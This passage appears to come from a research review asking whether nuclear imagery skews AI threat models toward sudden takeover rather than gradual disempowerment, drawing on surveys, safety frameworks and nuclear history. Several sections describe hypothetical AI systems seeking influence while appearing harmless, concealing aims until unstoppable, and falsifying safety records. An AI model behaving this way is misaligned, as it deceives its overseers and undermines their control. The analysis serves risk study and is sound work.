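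Planners also look for a moment of launch, which in AI usually means the release of a new model. A company may correctly judge every new model safe while people still gradually lose influence. Suppose that each of 100 decisions to rely more on AI leaves people with 99 per cent of the influence they had before. No single decision looks alarming, but by the end people have about 37 per cent of their original influence (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times).

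Real influence has no standard unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that any rating depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The rating also leaves open how influence is divided, so a few people might gain much of what everyone else loses. The paper's definition of permanent disempowerment is more useful than the scale. It requires that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People often delegate decisions, for instance to doctors and civil servants, while keeping the ability to change the rules or dismiss the person in charge. By this definition, anyone handing a task to AI should first check whether people could take it back, which they can't determine by reviewing the model alone.

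### Would the owners lose power too?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it. Wealth and power would probably become concentrated among a few people.

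Another question in the notes is how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control against their will. If AI reliably served them, they could find out what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes put the disempowerment of everyone, with the technical problem of controlling AI solved, at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

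Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this with the example of English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to manufacturers, though the manufacturers were also people. The notes contain a better reply, a scenario in which hundreds of companies adapt AI for different customers. Many customers prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down distant risks. They come to accept AI systems spending resources on the systems' own worthless goals. Careful owners keep their money for a time, but their share of the wealth shrinks as everyone else hands over more to the AI systems.

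That story is possible, though it requires a great many people to ignore good advice for a long time. The objection seems strong enough to reduce the claim from "humanity loses control" to "nearly everyone loses control". This matters for remedies, because spreading the ownership of AI would help against a small elite but might do little if the owners were losing control too. The nuclear picture still fits badly, since most people would lose their say without a launch or an explosion.

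### Would people notice and resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. Jedlička says that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe only feedback that makes things worse and a public that drifts into catastrophe without serious opposition. Past reactions to new machinery suggest that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI already has opponents, including hunger strikers and the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike drew attention to their demands. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

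Jedlička adds that countries differ. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party controls how companies use AI, and the United States regulates lightly. So he doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". He also thinks there could be a "social singularity", in which fear of superintelligence changes society before the technology arrives, by mobilising people who then slow it down or stop it.

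The charge that the scenarios contain only harmful feedback is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether states, markets and culture could correct one another, then argue that the corrections would often fail. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, and even some states that would "really put on the brakes", but he thought those states would fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička is right, however, that both accounts discuss resistance only very briefly. A country that fell behind might still control its own affairs if its neighbours left it alone.

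The machine-breakers are an awkward precedent for him because, as he admits, their direct effect was often short-lived. Timing may be the larger problem. A strike works because someone needs the strikers' labor, so people have the most leverage early on, when incomes are rising and they have the least to complain about. By the time the loss is obvious, they may have little left to withhold. The first people to lose out may also face human opponents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Jedlička likewise imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry.

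The August 2025 notes argue for waiting because the process is slow. A sudden takeover may leave no time to respond, whereas a slow one would let people study the problem as it develops, with better AI to help them. This is a sensible reason to give sudden risks priority today, but it assumes that people will still be able to respond later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that they might not. Every time an institution bypasses its human staff, they get less practice using their judgement, until officials have the legal authority to overrule an AI but no longer know enough to do it. The paper offers this as a theory, but it is plausible because people tend to lose skills they stop using.

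### Where slow and sudden catastrophe meet

Someone could accept all this and still think the bomb is the right image, because they expect an AI system, or a small group with access to one, to seize power suddenly, long before the slow process finishes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about the order of events. He treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome if nothing faster and more dramatic goes wrong first.

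Christiano described how a gradual loss of control could end in sudden collapse. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. At first they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Companies and governments fix the small failures they notice, and if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would frighten them into action. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off the first failures, which spread. The influence-seeking systems no longer have any reason to act as people want. People could even lose control without visible destruction, as when military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

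Kasirzadeh's power cuts work in much the same way, except that none of her systems needs to have goals of its own. In both stories the final event is quick and would make the news, but it is fatal only because of what happened in the years before it. Someone who watched only for the attack would miss the period when people could still have survived it.

People could also interrupt gradual disempowerment. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt breaks out, apparently from nowhere. A revolt might restore human control, but if the government put it down, he notes, the existing order could become stronger and last for decades. He also doesn't rule out takeover attempts by AI.

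The speed of AI progress affects which of these is most likely. Christiano's story depends on companies and governments having time to adopt AI widely. If progress were fast enough, he thought, much the same failure would happen inside one laboratory and look more like the stereotype he had rejected. With slower progress, a country could reduce both dangers by keeping enough trained people to run its power grid, hospitals and ministries without AI. Christiano expected any large effort of this kind to be very expensive, and a country that paid for it would be competing with others that had not.

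## Does nuclear imagery bias threat models toward sudden events?

A threat model is an account of what could go wrong with AI, who or what would cause it, and how. Nuclear imagery would bias threat models if it changed which scenarios people think of, how likely they find them, or what they fund and regulate, by more than the arguments for those scenarios justify. Focusing most effort on sudden takeover is justified if it is the more likely disaster or the one that leaves the least time to respond.

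It is also hard to show that the imagery is the cause. The obvious test is to change the image, keep the argument the same, and see whether people's worries change. Several experiments come close to this.

### What makes a risk frightening

In the late 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists asked groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, ahead of handguns, smoking and cars, while risk experts ranked it twentieth.

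Slovic later explained such gaps with two factors. The first, "dread", is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and fall on those who never chose them. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, but dread did more than unfamiliarity to make people want strict government regulation. Slovic attributed part of the fear of reactors to their association with nuclear weapons, so the image of the bomb has shaped fear of another technology at least once.

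Comparing AI with nuclear war presumably makes people dread AI more. Gradual disempowerment would score high on unfamiliarity, but it lacks the mass death that people dread. If Slovic's pattern holds for AI, people would demand strict rules against a sudden catastrophe before rules against gradual disempowerment, even if they thought the two equally likely.

That is an inference, and surveys of AI risk often measure something else. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rated 18 scenarios for likelihood and impact, which are only part of what Slovic studied. The survey also puts economic and existential risks in separate classes, so an economic change that slowly became existential would fit neither class well.

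People also tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities praises the stories about superintelligence in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, but warns that the ease of talking about a risk "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

### Beasts, viruses and bombs

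In the best-known experiment on metaphor and policy, in 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an invented city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. People who read the beast version were more likely to suggest policing and punishment, and less likely to suggest social reform, than people who read the virus version. The difference was under twenty percentage points, and hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence.

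Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment in 2014, with a control group that read no metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinions about crime policy had shifted since their first study, so the list of policies needed updating. With an updated list, they found the effect again. These results suggest that a metaphor can nudge people who have no settled view, but that the effect is small enough to disappear when researchers change the answer choices.

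Nuclear comparisons could have a larger effect than one word in a crime report, since people hear them for years. The effect could also be smaller, because AI researchers have usually already thought about the subject.

Metaphors for AI itself have had measurable effects in a narrower setting. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues described a chat assistant to users with metaphors that implied more or less competence. Users rated the assistant better when the metaphor implied less competence. So a metaphor can set expectations for a product, but the study didn't test whether one can change someone's idea of how civilisation might end.

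Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts to read. One was an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell whose title alludes to Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, and another was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which compares the race for AI with the Manhattan Project. The others were an older warning by Bill Joy and an ordinary news story from *Wired*. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, including one about whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves.

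This design can't isolate the effect of nuclear imagery, because the texts also differ in author, date and argument. In addition, none of the nine statements concerned a gradual loss of influence. A better experiment, which would be cheap to run, would use three versions of one text about AI risk. One would compare AI with nuclear weapons, another would compare it with climate change, and the third would make no comparison. Readers would then divide a fixed budget between preventing a sudden takeover and preventing a slow loss of control.

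### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often claim that the extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 split evenly between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans.

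Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about its immediate harms, and the third read about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to make their tone as similar as possible. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

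The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

The title slightly overstates the results. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They found no drop in the third experiment, which was larger. So a strong distraction effect looks unlikely, at least right after people read a few headlines.

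This leaves the question open for gradual disempowerment, because the experiments compare existential risks with immediate ones. A sudden takeover and a slow, permanent loss of influence both count as existential. If the headlines made readers think more about takeover and less about gradual loss, the averages would not show it. The immediate harms included job losses and misinformation, which might be early stages of gradual disempowerment. But someone can worry about losing a job without considering that most people might permanently lose their influence.

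*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, also notes that individuals' worries are a poor guide to how institutions set agendas, fund research or choose what to regulate. A ministry with ten staff has to choose between risks that one person can worry about at the same time.

### How experts divide the probability

The most quoted figure on AI and extinction doesn't show whether researchers expect a sudden event or a gradual one. It comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats, was how probable it is that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent. Someone who expects a robot uprising and someone who expects a comfortable decline could both have given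 that answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complains that it never specified a mechanism.

For an earlier survey, in August 2020, three researchers asked 135 people at the leading organisations in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Of those, 75 replied. The table combines two of the scenarios, war and misuse.

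| Scenario | Average share of the probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world | 16% |
| Many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people lose influence | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

These researchers gave the classic version, a sudden takeover, no more weight than the slow loss of influence, and 69 per cent said they thought the classic version less likely than when they joined the field. Yet the people who ran the survey noted that it had received far more scrutiny than the others. This is good evidence that the literature emphasised sudden takeover more than its readers' beliefs justified, but it doesn't show why.

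The table can also support the opposite impression, but its totals probably depend partly on how the survey divided the scenarios. War, misuse, hostile takeover and catastrophic failure, which all end in an event, together have 58 per cent, against 18 per cent for the only clearly gradual scenario. People tend to spread probability fairly evenly over the options they see, and most of these options end in an event. If the survey had split the slow scenario into economic, cultural and political versions, its total would probably have been higher.

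By 2026 some of the field's leaders wanted to change its priorities. Before a meeting on existential risk that year, 43 of 59 attendees said the field should put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned slightly toward putting less effort into preventing takeover by AI itself. The organisers had invited people who already shared many views, and some attendees may have read memos arguing for this change, so the result is weak evidence of what experts in general think. A permanent dictatorship could begin suddenly, with a coup, or gradually, through a long series of small steps.

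*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of a much broader group. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds and saw each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. The five risks they judged most severe over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, races between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The first and fifth differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, and concentration of power 18 per cent.

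Even assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Three of the five usually build up gradually: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. So a large panel of experts can take slow harms seriously when the list of risks includes them. If anything, the five-year limit lowers the estimates for slow harms.

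Field's survey suggests one reason the argument about extinction still leaves out gradual risks. Experts' answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't. Experts in the first cluster tend to think people can switch off an AI that misbehaves, while those in the second expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI stays an obedient tool, so people who debate only whether AI will rebel may never consider it.

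### What the safety frameworks cover

Companies and regulators have to write down which dangers they will test for, so their lists are better evidence of priorities than essays. The table below sorts the main risk categories in four frameworks. "Event" means the harm would probably arrive as an identifiable attack or accident. "Either" means it could also build up slowly.

| Framework | Event | Faster AI research | Either | Only gradual |
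|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones | Automated research | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI self-improvement | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | Machine-learning research | Harmful manipulation; misaligned AI | None |
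| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | None | Loss of control; harmful manipulation | None |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Half of the sixteen categories are events, and none is only gradual. Some of these placements are debatable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control to include both people passively ceding control and AI systems undermining it, so that category is under "either". The count also depends on how finely each framework divides threats, since Anthropic lists two kinds of chemical and biological threat and OpenAI lists one.

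A framework of this kind is also only one of a company's policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and its research on social impacts. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could happen slowly. One threshold depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do, and covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. But the policy counts this reliance because it gives an AI the chance to commit sabotage, and has no threshold for a society whose officials have simply stopped making decisions.

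The lean toward events is therefore real, but these categories don't clearly come from nuclear imagery. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and the benchmark for new weapons is a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic modeled its original "AI Safety Levels" on the safety levels of biological laboratories. If an outside image shaped this policy, it was more likely an escaped germ than a nuclear bomb.

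### From the warning to politics

The nuclear comparison is easier to trace into political speeches. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center helped draft. It would have required safety tests and made AI companies legally liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

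Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, investment or political conditions. Most presented AI as a separate agent that simply becomes more capable. Bareis and colleagues argue that stories of a sudden takeover make people feel they have only a short time to act, and that focusing on one future takes attention away from other problems.

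The first finding fits the claim that the literature leans toward sudden events, but the method probably exaggerates that lean. The search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which are more likely to match papers about rebellion than papers about dependence. The search also took place in September 2024, four months before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. The review asserts an effect on readers and politicians without testing it. One of its examples is odd because it counts the investor Marc Andreessen among those who brought the existential-risk agenda into American policy, though he has dismissed fears of AI as a moral panic.

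*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument more carefully. Even if talk of extinction and investment in AI rose together, the talk may not have caused the investment. ChatGPT could have caused both by alarming researchers and attracting investors. Nuclear imagery calls for the same caution, because it became prominent in 2023, when many people were looking for a way to describe what AI could suddenly do.

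### Choosing the bomb because readers know it

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz explain their choice of comparison, which authors seldom do. They chose nuclear arms control partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, and they say they put clarity and practical use ahead of a precise analogy. Such choices could keep the comparison in use, since each author who picks the bomb because readers know it makes it more familiar to the next author's readers.

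Fujimoto and Benz draw the nuclear comparison but still describe a slow danger, in which armies replace human operators with machines because machines are faster and perhaps cheaper, until nobody can meaningfully oversee the result. They also use nuclear history to argue for keeping people involved. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, distrusted it and correctly reported a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an automated system would leave room for that kind of disobedience.

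Kulveit and colleagues wrote about the economy, culture and the state, but Fujimoto and Benz narrow the scope to military matters, with one example from public health. That scope suits a paper about military AI, but a government that learned about gradual disempowerment only from papers like this might keep a human in every command post and do nothing about wages or taxes.

People who work on national security also consider slow losses, although nuclear strategy is part of their field. In a survey of experts for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54 per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The experts also warned of "cognitive debt", which builds up as people hand over their judgement to AI.

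### Other reasons to focus on sudden events

The idea that AI could rapidly improve itself would make people expect a sudden catastrophe even if nobody had ever built a nuclear bomb. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 arguments from debates about existential risk. Sceptics answer the fear of a fast takeover with points about engineering practice and physical limits. Some reason that because progress is gradual, an existential catastrophe isn't credible. They share their opponents' assumption that a catastrophe would be sudden, and they didn't need a nuclear analogy to reach it. Accounts of sudden takeover also appeared long before gradual scenarios. Jedlička cites examples from as early as 2008 and treats the gradual scenarios as recent.

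Deception is another reason. An AI that concealed its aims would behave well until nobody could stop it, so its betrayal would look sudden even if the danger had been growing for years. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect safety records while it works toward recommending a first strike. Their example involves nuclear weapons, but an AI that ran a bank could deceive its owners in the same way.

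Sudden events are also easier to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The survey defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That definition excludes an outcome in which everyone is alive but almost nobody has any influence.

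The same survey shows that forecasters can make estimates about slow change when an index tracks it. The median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such figures need cautious reading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that the wording of a question in one of the institute's earlier surveys changed people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. That is far larger than any effect of metaphor in the crime experiments.

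The law now reinforces this preference for countable events. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law gives companies a reason to keep such categories, but it can't explain why they chose them, because their voluntary frameworks came first and served as a foundation for the laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53's definition doesn't cover gradual losses, such as customers slowly giving up every decision that matters to them.

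## What does the image of the bomb leave out of nuclear history?

California's definition of a catastrophic AI risk covers only single incidents. A similar definition of nuclear risk would have missed much of nuclear history, such as the uranium miners who died of lung cancer one at a time over decades. The usual picture of the nuclear age also leaves them out, because it focuses on the explosion. Even in an all-out nuclear war, the explosions might cause only a small share of the deaths.

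### The famine after the war

For more than thirty years after Hiroshima, scientists who studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war looked mainly at fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. Some officials suspected there were other effects. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) quotes a 1958 memo in which an adviser told President Eisenhower that nobody knew what such a war would do to the weather or to crops.

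In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke a nuclear war would produce (Informed Comment, 2023). American and Soviet groups modelled the smoke's effects the next year, and the Americans called the result nuclear winter. The astronomer Carl Sagan, a member of the American group, announced the finding in Washington at Halloween. *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* (Fellman) reports that Sagan told his audience he wished it were only a ghost story.

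Bombs set cities on fire, and the fires produce black smoke. Rain soon washes out the smoke near the ground, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay there for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land below becomes colder and drier, and crops have less time to grow.

If a nuclear war between India and Pakistan put five million tonnes of black smoke into the stratosphere, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12 per cent in the first year, according to models that Robock and colleagues cite. The worst natural shortfall on record was far smaller. Wars like this could threaten one to two billion people with famine. A war between the United States and Russia could produce thirty times as much smoke, and about six billion people would starve. An earlier study by two of the same researchers estimated that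 the explosions in such a war would kill about 360 million.

The six billion figure depends on harsh assumptions. International trade stops, and each country gives its remaining food to as many people as it can keep active and lets the rest starve. But the model leaves out radiation and the loss of fertiliser, seeds and transport, which would make things worse.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists still disagree about the smoke. Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn or how high the smoke would rise. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little smoke rose high enough to have much effect on the climate. Critics replied that the group had modelled a suburb with far less to burn than a crowded Asian city.

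The theory of nuclear winter also changed the logic of deterrence. Strategists had assumed that an attacker should fear the enemy's retaliation. If the theory is right, a country that destroyed all its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack could still ruin its own harvests with the smoke. Robock and colleagues believe this prospect helped persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to end the arms race. It may well have, but both leaders had other reasons, and people who study nuclear winter are especially likely to see its influence.

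War planning changed much less. A 2024 report by the US National Academies, which Robock and colleagues quote, found that the Pentagon's models cover blast and some fallout but leave out the broader and longer-term effects. Vega (2023) blames an unwillingness to rethink nuclear strategy, and adds that NATO stifled discussion of the climate effects in the 1980s. Some strategists defend ignoring these effects, arguing that if the United States worried about the climate, it would look less willing to use its weapons and so deter its enemies less. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023) takes that concern seriously but still recommends revisiting the strategy, because deterrence might fail. So the people who plan nuclear wars, like the public, picture them as a set of explosions.

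### Is AI more like nuclear winter?

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay that likens AI to nuclear winter, security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that the extinction statement relies on an early Cold War idea of the nuclear threat and ignores what scientists learned later. They think AI is already disrupting society through disinformation that makes people distrust each other, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake images and recordings that weaken the shared sense of what is real.

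The comparison illustrates well how harm can spread through systems that everyone relies on to people who had no part in causing it. A war in Asia could ruin a farmer's harvest in Brazil. Similarly, an election full of fakes affects even voters who never use AI.

The comparison with nuclear winter is weaker on how the harm begins. Nuclear winter starts with a war that somebody orders on a particular day, so preventing the war also prevents the winter. AI disinformation has no such starting point. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario even reverses the order, with the slow damage first and the shock last.

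Nuclear winter also has a physical mechanism. Researchers disagree about how much smoke there would be, but they know what they would have to measure to find out. Nobody has a comparable model of how many fakes a society can absorb, and the evidence that algorithms increase polarisation is mixed. Finally, the smoke would clear after some years, whereas gradual disempowerment is frightening largely because it might be permanent.

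### Slow harm without a war

Nuclear technology has done a lot of slow harm in peacetime. Between 1944 and 1986, companies dug nearly 30 million tons of uranium ore from Navajo land in the American Southwest and left more than 500 abandoned mines. At Hanford in Washington State, where the government made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, 177 underground tanks hold about 200 million litres of radioactive waste. Estimates of the clean-up cost run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

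Fallout travelled much further than the people who ran the tests expected. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) reports that fallout from the Trinity test alone reached 46 American states within ten days. The US National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests, which people took in mostly through milk, would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers.

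The range is so wide because nobody can tell a cancer that fallout caused from any other. Regulators usually assume that risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe, which they call the linear no-threshold model. A common estimate puts the added risk of fatal cancer at about 5 per cent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If 100 million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, the expected number of deaths is

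$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 5{,}000$$

About 20 million of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no hospital would notice 5,000 more. Radiation experts warn against treating such sums as a count of real victims, because the evidence at very low doses is weak. But if the assumption behind them is right, a test programme could kill thousands of people and no one could identify the victims.

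The image of the bomb leaves out where the uranium came from. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from the Belgian Congo, and the historian Gabrielle Hecht (2012) reports in *An elemental force* that African countries supplied between 20 and 50 per cent of the Western world's uranium in any year of the Cold War. Hecht studies how people decide what counts as "nuclear", a status she calls nuclearity. A 1995 US government report on nuclear proliferation listed no "nuclear activities" in Gabon, Niger or Namibia. Hecht notes in *Africa and the Nuclear World* that these three countries produced over a quarter of the world's uranium that year.

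Leaving out mines made some sense in a report about weapons, since mining ore is a long way from building a bomb, but it makes much less sense when considering the miners. Experts had long known that uranium miners took more radiation into their bodies than any other workers in the industry. Hecht asks whether a mine can be a nuclear workplace if nobody measures its radiation, as happened in some South African mines. If it doesn't count as one, its owners can more easily avoid monitoring it, leaving miners who fall ill with no record to prove the cause. She found that the illnesses from four decades of uranium mining in Gabon remain invisible. Niger, by contrast, became notorious in 2003, when its uranium appeared in a story about weapons.

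### Bears, bombers and a stuck valve

Nuclear history also includes many accidents and false alarms. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* lists close calls in 1962, 1983 and 1995. In discussions of AI, people usually bring up the Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov disbelieved in September 1983. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) concludes that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide by spotting patterns faster than people can, but could also report an attack that isn't happening.

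A stranger case occurred on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm, which also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tells this story in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which he wrote to test two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the pessimistic one in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly connected that the trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. In such systems, serious accidents are rare but bound to happen eventually. Extra safety devices can make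 things worse, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at Berkeley had reached a more hopeful conclusion from studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but seldom fail. They found leaders who put safety first, plenty of backups, constant training, and junior staff who could stop an operation when they saw something wrong.

America's nuclear forces had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident, so Sagan expected their record to support the hopeful theory. Instead he found many near misses, which the organisations involved had often explained away. Some safeguards had created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had really destroyed the base. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs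 on board. If it had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have in a real attack.

This dispute is hard to settle. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war look like good evidence for reliability, but they are also consistent with Perrow's claim, which was only that accidents come sooner or later. The two theories do differ on how much an organisation can learn, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 gives some support to each.

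A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected the reactor. This looks like one of Perrow's accidents, and it was his main example. But Guerra and Khlaaf point out that a 1975 government study had estimated that accidents of this type were among the most likely. So people had foreseen this one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had moved away from the study earlier in 1979 because of gaps in its data and methods.

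Verma and Williams (2025) describe the 2011 Fukushima disaster as partly a "slow disaster". Engineers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, some forty years before the tsunami. Someone who looks only at the day of the accident will miss most of the decisions that caused it.

### How safe is safe enough?

Nuclear regulators try to prevent such accidents by setting a limit on risk and making the operator show that the plant stays below it. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding whether to accept it, which in a democracy is up to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power he proposed an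 upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly equal to the everyday risks that people accept.

To estimate the risk, engineers list the ways an accident could start and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant's main cooling fails once in a thousand years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, all three fail together with a yearly probability of

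$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0000001$$

or once in ten million years. But suppose both pumps stand in the same basement, so that whatever stops the first also stops the second half the time. The last factor then becomes 0.5, and the accident is fifty times as likely. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators along with everything else on the lower floors.

American regulators now aim for less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have together run for about 20,000 years, and five have had major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is one per 4,000 years, two and a half times the American limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those reactors were old and Chernobyl's lacked a full containment building, but it still suggests that risk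 calculations tend to leave something out.

### Applying reactor rules to AI

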